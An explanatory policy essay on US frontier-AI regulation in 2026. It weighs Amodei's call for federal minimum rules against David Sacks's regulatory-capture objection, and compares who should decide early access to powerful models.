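In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Obeying it would not protect a company from being sued for negligence, so a developer whose early-access customers misused a model could still be liable even if the model had passed every required test.

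### Sacks's reply

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to hurt its competitors. He argued that testing and audits are fixed costs that large developers can absorb, especially if they sell a single family of models (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Businesses that customise many small models can't spread the cost that way.

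The arithmetic supports him. If the required tests cost $20 million per model, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the summer of 2026, but 40% of the revenue of a startup that earns $50 million a year.

The answer depends on which models the law covers. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

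He has a point about fixed thresholds. If a modern AI chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Chips twice as fast need half the time, so each new generation brings the threshold within reach of smaller companies.

A threshold based on what a model can do would stay useful for longer and would exclude most small business models. The executive order uses one, but companies can't see it and so can't plan around it. Congress could combine the two approaches by using computing power to decide which models need a cheap first test, and requiring full audits only for those that show dangerous abilities. That would address most of the objection about cost. It would also catch small but dangerous models better than a rule that exempted small companies. This matters because safety advocates worry about downloadable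 models whose safeguards users can remove.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told him to "go ahead, you guys are the frontier", according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. No company needs permission to slow down, but one that does so alone risks falling behind its competitors, so a developer might sincerely ask for a rule that binds all of them. Anthropic's commercial interest in the rules is a good reason to examine the details, but not to reject the idea.

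### Why public rules may take time

A bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. But in September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies were responsible for making AI safe. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, adds that any new law would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

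The White House instead arranged another voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on 29 September six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. VandeHei and Allen found that by early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

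### Comparing the arrangements

| | Developer chooses | Government chooses | Developer chooses under public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model and its users | Knows foreign attackers and critical systems | Can use both, if outside testers get enough access |
| Accountability | Mainly to owners and customers | To voters, but only if they can see what officials did | To courts, regulators and the public |
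| Speed | Can admit a customer within days | Up to 30 days for a review, though officials can stop a release in hours | Slow to write, then as fast as its deadlines |
| Likely favourites | Large customers, business partners and well-known firms | Government agencies, domestic firms and companies with access to officials | Firms that can afford to comply |

Expertise is only a limited reason to let the government decide who gets access first, because officials may act before consulting their experts. In the dispute over Fable 5, officials acted after calls from company executives, and experts at CAISI, the government's own testing centre, joined the decision only after the shutdown. A required test with a written result might have involved them earlier.

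Letting the government choose who gets access does not remove favouritism either. Officials opposed Glasswing's expansion partly to protect the government's own use of Mythos. An official deciding which companies may use a scarce model therefore has a conflict of interest, much as a developer does when an applicant is also an investor or a big customer.

The developer is still best placed to choose individual users, because it checks their identities and can see what they do with the model. But it should not also write the standard by which others judge its choices. A public body should probably set the criteria for early access, which the developer would apply, and hear complaints. The government would keep the power to block a dangerous release, but it would have to decide by a deadline and give reasons, some of them in confidence.

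Such rules would still require difficult judgements. Lifland doubts that disputes over blocking models can be avoided while the science of measuring their risks is so immature, but would rather leave those decisions to the government than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. If a threat is urgent, officials may also need to act before they can fully explain why. They could then issue a temporary order that lapses after perhaps two weeks unless they justify it.

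Some of this can be done without a new law. The White House could publish its framework, including the deadlines and the criteria for trusted partners, and leave out only the classified tests. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish how many applicants they refuse access to their most capable security models, and why, without naming anyone. Applicants could then see whether small hospitals and foreign utilities are failing the same checks that large banks pass.
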